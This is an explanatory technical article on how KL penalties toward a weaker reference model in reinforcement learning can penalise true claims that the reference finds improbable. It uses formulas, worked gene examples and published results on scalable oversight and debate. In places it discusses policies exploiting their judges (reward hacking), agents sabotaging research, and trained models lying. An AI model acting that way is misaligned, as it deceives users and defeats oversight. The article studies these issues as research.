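# How a KL penalty toward a weaker model charges for true claims that model finds improbable

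## KL penalties, reference models and why a weaker model is used as the reference

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it, by trial and error, toward outputs that earn a high score. During reinforcement learning, they often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier model. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is meant to discourage gibberish and cheating, but it can also penalize true statements.

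In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved it. The model was internal and closed to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Suppose a different model, still in training, has worked out the same result. Its developers penalize it for departing from an older model, which learned from decades of text in which mathematicians took the conjecture to be true. When asked whether the conjecture holds, the older model answers "no" perhaps once in a thousand tries, so the newer model is penalized for answering "no" even though that answer is correct.

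### The objective and the direction of the divergence

The model in training is the *policy*. For each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The fixed model whose distribution the policy pays for leaving is the *reference model*. The *reward* is a number that scores an output, and it can come from an automatic check of correctness, such as matching a known answer (a *verifiable reward*), or from a *judge*, the person or model whose verdict supplies the reward when no such check exists. Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference, *x* for the prompt, *y* for the output and *r* for the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

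$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The sum leaves out *x* because the prompt stays the same throughout. With natural logarithms the divergence comes out in *nats*. The *penalty strength* β is the number of reward units charged per nat.

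The KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two models. In the divergence from policy to reference, each output contributes the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, weighted by how often the policy produces that output. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy gives each a probability of one half. If the reference gives A a probability of 1 percent, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If the reference gives A a probability of one in ten thousand, the divergence is about 3.9 nats, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With the two models swapped, the same cases give about 0.64 and 0.69 nats, and the divergence never exceeds 0.7 however improbable the reference finds A. The swapped version weights each answer by how often the reference produces it, so an answer the reference almost never produces contributes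 very little.

Training normally uses the version of KL divergence that grows without limit, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the reverse KL. Lambert describes its effect as a large penalty wherever the new model puts substantial probability on something to which the reference assigns low probability. The penalty for avoiding an output is fairly small, because an output that the new model never produces adds nothing to the sum, even if the reference produces it often.

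Developers can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from samples. The policy generates an answer, and for each token (a word or a piece of one) the training code records the log-probability that each model assigns to it. Adding up these log-probabilities for each model and subtracting the reference's total from the policy's gives the log-ratio for the whole answer. The average log-ratio over many answers estimates the KL. Tokens that both models consider equally likely add nothing, so in a long answer most of the penalty may come from the few tokens whose probabilities differ. A single answer can have a negative log-ratio if the reference assigns it a higher probability than the policy does, but the expected log-ratio over the policy's own outputs is never negative.

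### Where the penalty came from and what it is for

The idea of rewarding a system while penalising it for departing from some prior behaviour comes from control theory. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences, namely melodies and drug-like molecules. They trained one network on data, froze a copy, and penalised a second network for diverging from the copy while it learned to earn a reward. For melodies, the reward was based on rules of music theory. These rules capture only part of what makes a melody pleasing, so the frozen network had to supply the rest.

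Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) later applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on signals in people's replies, such as positive sentiment and the length of the conversation. They split the penalty into two terms. The log-probability under the reference model rewards realistic word choices, and the negative log-probability under the policy rewards variety, which dialogue models need because they tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

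Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added the penalty to the method from which modern chatbot training developed. They had people pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a *reward model* to predict the picks. They then trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to maximize the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they set a target divergence, raising β when the policy exceeded it and lowering β when the policy fell below it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same penalized reward to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

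One original purpose of the KL penalty was to keep text fluent. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They wrote that without the penalty, a policy trained to score well on a sentiment classifier would drift into incoherent text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) similarly says that the penalty rewards sequences that are likely under the original model and "therefore fluent". That inference is sound enough for grammar, but the probability a model gives to a sentence reflects everything it has learned from text, including which claims people commonly make about the world, so a fluent sentence can be improbable simply because few people believe it.

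The penalty is also used to preserve abilities the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on how far it has moved from the original in KL divergence, measured on the new task. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. The result is weaker support for the penalty than it looks, because Lambert's formula for it averages over the original model's outputs, while the usual penalty averages over the outputs of the model being trained. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions close to the original anyway.

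For safety, the most important purpose of the KL penalty is to protect against a faulty reward. A reward model is trained on a limited range of samples, and a high score means little outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The danger remains when a language model scores outputs directly. In every setup tried in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single policy trained on such scores learned to exploit the model judging it.

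The KL penalty is less widely used than it was. In his textbook, Lambert calls it the most popular form of control in preference training as of 2026, but his lecture on the same material, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes reasoning models and agents trained without it. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference model. When Lambert and his co-workers trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than reward models. Developers increasingly do without the reference model where results can be checked automatically. The penalty remains appealing where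 the reward depends on somebody's judgment, which is also where the hardest questions about supervising AI systems arise.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its judge

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a model more able than its supervisor. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) define it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. A judge who cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one will sometimes reward the wrong one, and training will then reinforce it.

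In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one remedy. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, each with an incentive to expose the flaws in the other's case. A judge reads the exchange and decides who is right, and that decision sets the rewards. In many versions, the debaters narrow the dispute step by step to a single sub-question, and the judge settles only that. The hope is that honest answers become the best strategy, because an able opponent can point out flaws that a judge alone would miss. Buhl and colleagues do not think the method can yet support a strong argument that a system is safe. Among other things, it needs assurance that the debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn high reward, and a way to stop a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with a feasible amount of computation.

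*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) allows the judge to be either a human or "a weaker, trusted model". Such a model could also serve as the reference. It would then only supply the probabilities used to compute the penalty, instead of deciding the reward as a judge does.

### The case for a weaker, honest reference

In ordinary practice, the reference ends up weaker than the policy. In Ziegler's and Stiennon's experiments, the policy began as a copy of its reference and diverged from it as it learned. Any training run that teaches the policy something new gives it knowledge the reference lacks. A developer could also choose a weaker reference on purpose, such as an older model of the same family, which would use the same tokens and so allow the token-by-token comparison.

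*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest published reasoning for that choice. If an agent is tied to a policy that people trust, it will rarely do what the trusted policy would almost never do. The trusted policy only has to be reliable at avoiding the particular outcomes its designers fear, even if it is not wise or good in every respect. This protection depends on the direction of the divergence, KL(policy‖reference). If the reference gives a certain lie a probability of one in a million, a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can tell it at most about 1.2 percent of the time. Within 1 nat the ceiling rises to about 9.5 percent, so good protection requires a tight limit. Measures based on plain differences between probabilities protect even less, because a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred is a difference of less than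 0.01.

An older or less able model has clear attractions as a reference, though Cohen and colleagues do not discuss choosing one for those qualities. People have had longer to test an older model. A weaker one is presumably worse at building deceptions that its supervisors cannot detect, and supervisors can check a larger share of what it produces. The reference also stays fixed, so a policy that learns to fool the judge cannot raise the probability that the reference assigns to a given answer. For a developer who doubts the judge, an honest reference of this kind looks like an easy safeguard.

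A KL penalty can fail as a safeguard when the reference is only a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. Cohen and colleagues proved that a policy can then come close to maximal reward while its KL divergence from the reference stays small. In unfamiliar situations the imitator has to leave some probability on behaviour those people would never show, and reinforcement learning can amplify it. An experiment using a KL penalty toward the language model Mixtral-8x7B gave results in line with the theory, which the researchers called bad though not catastrophic. Language models begin as imitators of human text, so treating an older model as honest is a substantial assumption.

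Even an honest anchor can be sincerely wrong and give almost no probability to a correct finding, as with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Such findings are among the valuable outputs, since developers want oversight so that they can use answers they could not have reached or checked unaided. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, on questions that would take people five to fifteen days of work. They fear that it might sabotage the research with false results, which is a good reason to want an honest anchor. But if the older model used as the anchor would already give the right answers, the company would have little need of the newer one. In the version of the safety case that UK AISI posted online, honesty means outputting correct answers, so a policy that repeats its anchor's sincere mistake fails that standard.

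An *improbable truth* is a true claim to which the reference gives low probability, and a *plausible falsehood* is a false claim to which it gives substantial probability. Nobody appears to have tested the following argument by training a model against a deliberately weaker reference and counting the improbable truths it stops producing. A KL penalty toward a weaker reference depends only on the two models' probabilities, so it penalises an improbable truth exactly as much as a falsehood that the policy produces equally often and to which the reference gives equally low probability. Training will favour the plausible falsehood when the penalty on the improbable truth outweighs the extra reward that the judge gives for the truth.

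## What a KL penalty charges for a single claim

An example with a fictional disease and made-up numbers shows how to calculate the penalty on a single claim. Suppose someone asks which gene causes a certain rare disease. Textbooks named one gene for decades, but recent work has shown that a different gene is responsible. The reference model learned mostly from the older literature, so it gives the textbook answer (F, the plausible falsehood) probability 0.2 and the correct answer (T, the improbable truth) probability 0.001. It also gives probability 0.001 to L, a lie that names an unrelated gene. The remaining 0.798 covers every other reply, including those that name no gene.

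A model can word each answer in countless ways, so these probabilities are totals over all the texts that give the answer.

### Always giving the same answer

Suppose the policy always answers T. Its own probability for T is 1 and the reference's is 0.001, so the log-ratio is ln(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats, every time. In general, always making a claim of reference probability *p* costs

$$\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

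nats. This quantity is the claim's *surprisal*. Always answering F costs 1.61 nats. Always answering L costs 6.91 nats, exactly as much as always answering T.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) expresses the KL divergence as the average surprisal, under the reference, of what the policy produces, minus the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Jaques and colleagues split the penalty into the same two terms when they trained chatbots. Entropy reduces the penalty for a policy that varies its answers, but a policy that gives only one answer has no variety among answers to offset that answer's surprisal, so the full surprisal remains.

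The surprisal is the minimum penalty. The penalty is 6.91 nats if the policy words T the way the reference does on the rare occasions when the reference answers T, and wording it differently increases the penalty.

Surprisal rises by only 2.30 nats each time a claim becomes ten times less probable. A claim that the reference makes once in a million tries therefore has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, only twice that of T, although it is a thousand times rarer. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 reward units for always answering T and 0.08 for always answering F.

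### Giving an answer some of the time

A policy can also give an answer with some probability *s* between 0 and 1. Whenever it gives the answer, the log-ratio is ln(*s*/*p*). The cheapest way to handle the remaining cases is to keep all the other answers in the same proportions as the reference, which makes the log-ratio for each of them ln((1−*s*)/(1−*p*)). Weighting the two log-ratios by how often they occur gives the cost of moving an answer from probability *p* to probability *s*:

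$$s\ln\frac{s}{p}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}.$$

If a policy answers T 10 percent of the time, each T answer has a log-ratio of 4.61. Every other answer has a log-ratio of about −0.10, because the policy gives it slightly less often than the reference does. The weighted average is 0.37 nats.

| How often the policy gives the answer | Cost in nats if the answer is T | Cost in nats if the answer is F |
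|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 5.89 | 1.15 |
| Always | 6.91 | 1.61 |

The costs for L are the same as those for T.

A hundredfold increase in the probability of T, from 0.001 to 0.1, incurs a KL penalty of about 0.37 nats, which is only about 5 percent of the penalty for always saying T. Most of the penalty comes at higher probabilities, and going from saying T half the time to always saying it adds another 4.15 nats. The same 0.37 nats would still produce a much larger increase in F, from 20 percent to about 59 percent.

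A 10 percent chance of the truth is more useful when the user can check the answers. The chance that at least one of *n* independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to study which problems a model can solve in many attempts. With *s* = 0.1 and 20 samples, the chance is 88 percent. A user with an automatic check could then pick out the right gene, but without one they would see about two T answers among the 20 and have no reason to prefer them.

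Omitting an answer also incurs little penalty. If the reference gives an answer with probability *p*, the penalty for never giving it is ln(1/(1−*p*)) nats. The reference gives F a fifth of the time, but a policy that has learned that F is wrong can stop giving it for a penalty of 0.22 nats. The penalty for never giving T is a thousandth of a nat, which does almost nothing to stop a policy from omitting the right gene.

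### The policy that training aims at

These costs have to be set against the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by *Z*, the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

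The proof takes a few lines. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of π*:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Put this into the training objective. The reference's probabilities cancel, and for each prompt the objective becomes

$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof for AI agents, traces the result to earlier research that treated control as a problem of statistical inference.

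Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the probabilities held before any evidence arrives. The factor exp(*r*/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the probabilities after the update. Under a strong penalty, the reward counts as weak evidence, so the update is modest, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it. Even a small difference in reward can overturn the prior when the penalty is weak.

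This reading describes well what the penalty does, but how far it justifies the penalty depends on the prior. A Bayesian who had read the recent work on the disease would not start from the probabilities of someone who had read only old textbooks. The formula for π* contains only the reference, the reward and β, so if the newer model knows the right gene, that knowledge can affect the best policy only through the reward.

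Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the target. A low probability for T in π* is a problem with the target, so more computation or a better optimizer would only bring the policy closer to π*.

For example, suppose the judge gives T a reward of 1, F a reward of 0.9 and everything else 0. The best policy at different penalty strengths is then as follows.

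| β | Odds of T to F | Probability of T | Probability of F | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.4% | 60.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 1.3% | 98.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 0.037 | 3.6% | 96.4% | almost 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 42.6% | 57.4% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 99.1% | 0.9% | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty is weak in the sense that it lets the policy abandon nearly all the answers that made up 80 percent of the reference's output. Yet the policy gives the wrong gene 98.6 percent of the time, even though the judge prefers the right one. At β = 0.05, T is 36 times as common as it was under the reference, but most answers are still F.

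### How large the reward margin must be

The total *Z* is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. What remains is a rule for their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(T)}{\pi^*(F)}=\frac{p_T}{p_F}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_T-r_F}{\beta}\right).$$

In Bayesian terms, the reference's odds of 1 to 200 are the prior odds, and the exponential is the strength of the evidence. T becomes the more likely answer only if the evidence is stronger than 200 to 1. The reward margin, *r*_T − *r*_F, must therefore satisfy

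$$r_T-r_F>\beta\ln\frac{p_F}{p_T}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 5.30β, where 5.30 is the difference between the two surprisals, 6.91 and 1.61. The condition therefore means that the extra reward for the truth must exceed the extra KL penalty for always saying it.

With a margin of 0.1, the odds of T to F are about 0.04 at β = 0.05 and about 110 at β = 0.01. T and F are equally likely at β ≈ 0.019. The odds change sharply because they depend exponentially on the margin divided by β.

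*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves the odds rule and checks it on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two groups of outputs earned high rewards. The common group had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 0.017, while the rarer group had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.0026. Under the rule, the policy should switch from the common group to the rarer one when β falls below about 0.132. The trained policies put more probability on the common group at β = 0.15 and on the rarer one at β = 0.10.

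The toy experiment confirms the odds rule cleanly, but its policy can represent any distribution over its 100 outputs, while a large network trained for a limited time may stop well short of π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cautions that in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain KL distance. The odds rule therefore describes where the objective pushes a policy more reliably than it predicts where a particular run will end.

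The margin in the rule is the difference between the rewards the judge actually gives. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the same formula to diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise), points out that a reward that ranks two outputs the wrong way round makes the worse one more probable than it should be. Suppose the judge scores F 0.1 higher than T. The odds of T to F then fall from the reference's 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,500 at β = 0.05, and to about 1 in 4 million at β = 0.01. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the odds of T only when the judge gives T the higher reward.

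An automatic check offers the largest margin. Suppose it gives T a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the probability of success under the best policy for rewards of this kind:

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With *p* = 0.001, the best policy names the right gene 96 percent of the time at β = 0.1, 13 percent at β = 0.2 and 0.7 percent at β = 0.5. The rate is 50 percent at β ≈ 0.145, where the penalty strength times the surprisal of T almost exactly equals the reward.

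Above that point, rewarding a rare truth hardly changes the policy. *SAGE* (2026), which studies long chains of reasoning that earn a reward only at the end, proves a bound for this situation. If the reference earns any reward with probability *p*, and the largest possible reward is *R*, the probability of any set of outputs can change by at most (exp(*R*/β) − 1)*p*. In the gene example, this limit is 0.64 percentage points at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the change, which is consistent with the large change in the policy there.

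If *p* is zero, the surprisal is infinite and no finite reward can offset the penalty for making the claim. Matrenok and colleagues show that when the reference gives every successful output zero probability, the best policy is the reference itself. This is a limiting case for ordinary language models. Wu and colleagues explain that the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every permitted token a probability above zero, so every permitted text has some chance of appearing.

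Apart from the penalty, a very improbable claim is hard to learn because training can reward only what the policy produces. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference and draws eight answers to the gene question, the chance that T appears among them is less than 1 percent. A policy that is already more knowledgeable than its reference may produce T often, which lets training reward it, but the KL penalty still applies.

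### When the judge gives both answers the same reward

A judge who cannot tell whether T or F is right may reward them equally. The margin is then zero, the exponential equals 1, and the odds of T to F stay at 0.005 whatever β is, so a smaller penalty does not improve T's odds against F. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for any two equally rewarded answers.

The probability of T can still rise a little as the policy drops answers that the judge scores low. If the judge rewards T and F equally and everything else much less, the probability of T can approach 1 in 201, or about 0.5 percent. The result is the same as sampling answers from the reference and discarding those that the judge scores low. Both genes would remain, but the textbook gene would still appear 200 times as often.

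GX-Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, by asking it to pick 1 or 2 at random. They gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else, and tried several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The odds rule explains the tilt toward 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, so chance events during training evidently matter too. Both answers were correct, so the experiment tests what happens to the ratio between correct answers, not between a true claim and a false one. The researchers also devised a correction to the reward that makes the good answers more equally likely.

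In theory, equal rewards would preserve a skewed ratio even without a KL penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log-ratio of two outcomes under idealized learning changes only if their rewards differ. So if the policy starts as a copy of the reference and T and F earn equal rewards, their ratio stays at 1 to 200 with or without the penalty.

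Learning with the penalty and learning without it give different results when the reference is weaker than the policy from the start. Suppose the policy is a newer model whose training data includes the recent work. Before reinforcement learning it answers T 60 percent of the time and F 5 percent, so its odds are 12 to 1 in favour of the right gene. The judge rewards the two answers equally. Without a penalty, idealized learning would leave the odds at 12 to 1. With a penalty toward the older reference, the best policy has odds of 1 to 200 for every β above zero. A small β pulls the policy toward those odds slowly, so a short run could end with T still ahead. This is a deduction from the formulas, not an observed result. If it is right, the penalty would train the newer model away from a correct answer that it already favoured.

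### Declining to answer

The policy can also decline to name a gene. Suppose the reference gives such replies, called N, a total probability of 0.3. The odds rule applies to any pair of answers, so T is more likely than N only if its reward exceeds N's by more than β ln(300), or 5.70β. For F, the threshold is only 0.41β.

At β = 0.05, these thresholds are about 0.29 and 0.02. If the judge gives a bonus of 0.1 for naming any gene at all, F becomes about 5 times as likely as N, while N remains about 41 times as likely as T. The bonus was meant to encourage useful answers, but nearly all the probability it adds goes to the wrong one.

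If the judge learns enough to recognize F as wrong, the policy can drop F with a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats from the reference. Most of the probability that F loses will go to other replies that already have high probability under the reference. A judge who can rule out the textbook gene but cannot confirm the new one may well reward T no more than N. In that case, the best policy declines to answer 300 times for every time it names the right gene.

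## Why the penalty cannot tell a sincere claim from a lie

In the gene example, a policy that always names the right gene (T) incurs a KL penalty of 6.91 nats, and so does a policy that always names an unrelated gene (L). L's answer is false, but it is a lie only if the policy believes something else. The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, so a claim's truth and the policy's belief in it can affect the penalty only through those probabilities.

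### Truth, sincerity, lies and misleading truths

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system *truthful* if what it states is true and *honest* if it states only what it believes. A claim is sincere when the speaker believes it, so an honest system makes only sincere claims, some of which will be false if its beliefs are false. For example, an older model that names the textbook gene (F) because it never learned of the recent work is being honest, but its claim is false.

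The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. A lie can therefore be true by accident. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there.

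People can also deceive with true statements. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. A language model could do something similar over a whole conversation. If someone asked about a genetic test that reads only the textbook gene, the model could describe how precisely the test reads that gene and how many hospitals use it, without mentioning that a different gene causes the disease. Every sentence would be true and sincere, but the user would still end up with a false belief.

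To apply these definitions to a language model, researchers have to decide what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief about a fact to be the answer it gives consistently when asked several times in neutral terms. They compare that answer with what the model says when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A KL penalty does not compare what a model says in one context with what it says in another.

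Evans and colleagues define an AI lie without reference to belief, as a false statement selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure for it to be true.

Suppose the policy believes a true claim, T, but training has taught it to answer with a false one, F, which earns almost the same reward at a much lower penalty. The reference makes an honest mistake when it says F, but the policy is lying if it says F and means the user to accept it, because it believes T. The penalty would then have helped cause the lie, even though the reference is honest.

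### Swapping the labels

For each prompt, the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to each output. It does not depend on whether an output is true or whether the policy believes it. So two outputs with the same probability under the reference contribute equally to the penalty if the policy produces them equally often. *Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, describes the divergence from a model to human speakers as a measure of whether the humans would say what the model says.

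Suppose the policy answers T 90 percent of the time, F 5 percent and L 0.1 percent, and divides the remaining 4.9 percent among other replies in the reference's proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is 5.92 nats. If we swap the probabilities of T and L, the policy gives the unrelated gene 90 percent of the time and the right one 0.1 percent. The divergence is still 5.92 nats, because the reference gives both answers probability 0.001 and the sum therefore contains the same terms.

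This result does not depend on the logarithm. Any penalty computed from the two distributions alone is the same before and after the exchange. With the two models in the opposite order, the divergence is 2.50 nats both times. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, is 0.899 both times. To penalize T and L differently, a penalty must use other information, such as the content of the answers or a check of the facts.

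If the facts were different and L named the right gene, T would be false and L true, but with both models unchanged, every such penalty would stay the same. This thought experiment is realistic only for facts that did not affect what the reference learned. Otherwise, different facts might have led scientists to publish different papers, and a reference trained on those papers would have given different probabilities. Where the reference has learned the facts, its probabilities carry information about what is true, so the penalty can discourage falsehoods.

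### What a KL penalty controls and what it guarantees

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a similar exchange to prove a limit on training with verifiable rewards. The proof concerns an automatic checker that accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones. Any division of the accepted responses into correct and incorrect has an opposite, in which every accepted response changes sides. The checker gives the same rewards under both divisions, so training proceeds identically. An update that makes incorrect responses rarer under one division makes correct responses rarer under the other. So no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

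A KL penalty does control how far the policy moves. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the divergence never exceeds (1 − *a*)/β, where *a* is the share of responses that the checker accepts at the start. The divergence in turn limits how much the rate of accepted errors can change:

$$|\,e_\pi-e_{\text{ref}}\,|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

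Here *e* is the probability that a model gives an incorrect response that the checker accepts.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary penalty strengths. The inequality guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the reference's only if the divergence is at most 0.02 nats. If the checker accepts half of the reference's responses and gives a reward of 1 for each acceptance, ensuring in advance that the divergence stays that small requires a β of 25. The best policy would then raise acceptance only from 50 to 51 percent, so training would achieve almost nothing. A weaker penalty may still keep errors down in practice, but these bounds do not guarantee it.

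The inequality also doesn't determine whether the error rate rises or falls. Moya and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has one correct and one incorrect response, the checker accepts both, and the policy favours the correct one more strongly than the reference does. A penalty that restores the reference's ratio between the two responses steadily makes the policy less correct. Differentiating the KL divergence for the same case gives a pull in the same direction. The newer model that began with odds of 12 to 1 for T would shift toward F in this way.

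The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible division, but Moya and colleagues stress that a method may still succeed on a particular task. Extra information about correctness can break the symmetry. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When they audited about a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2 percent of the model's responses were correct.

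### Two reasons an honest reference finds a claim improbable

An honest reference that has learned enough about the unrelated gene to rule out L will almost never give L as its answer. A developer chooses an honest reference to discourage false claims like this, which an honest, informed speaker would refuse to make. The reference will almost never give T either, but only because it lacks the evidence for T. It may be equally confident that both answers are false, and the penalty uses the same reference probability, 0.001, for each.

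Ignorance can also make a lie too probable, because a reference model that imitates trusted people leaves some probability on statements they would never make. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay close to such an imitator and still have infinite divergence from the people. Suppose the people never tell a certain lie, while the imitator and the policy each tell it 5 percent of the time. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.05 nats. The policy's divergence from the people is infinite because they give the lie zero probability and the policy does not.

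The reference model may have the relevant information and still give a true claim a low probability. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize correct answers from the models' internal activity. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in the samples. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples, this result shows that the information was present in the model, but not that the model believed the answer.

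Caution can also hide a correct answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that prompts that let a model reply "unsure" can suppress correct answers in which it has little confidence, even though those answers often still rank high among its possible next words. Admitting uncertainty is a good quality in a reference, but a reference that does so could give T a lower probability than one that guesses, which would raise the penalty for T.

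### Honest references and the average lie

A KL penalty toward an honest reference may still make lies rarer on average, and there is good evidence that it does when the reference has the information needed to answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models on questions whose answers appeared in the prompt, under a reward that could favour deception. In one setting, most answers were deceptive under a weak KL penalty, and the rate of deception fell toward zero as the penalty grew stronger. In another, where the feedback was better at catching deception, the penalty mattered much less. Every prompt gave the reference the relevant facts, so the experiment shows how the penalty affects false claims that the reference can identify as false. It included no true claims to which the reference would assign low probability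 for lack of information.

For such claims, a stronger penalty can weaken the effect of the judge's preference for the truth. T and L have the same reference probability, so by the odds rule their ratio under the best policy depends only on the reward margin and β. If the judge gives T 0.1 more than L, T is 7.4 times as likely as L at β = 0.05 but only 1.2 times as likely at β = 0.5. If the judge instead gives L 0.1 more than T, the ratios are reversed, and a stronger penalty helps T. An honest reference is therefore more useful when the judge rewards lies than when the judge rewards the truth, and its average effect depends on how many of the claims to which it assigns low probability are true.

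### Plans to deceive and lies across many prompts

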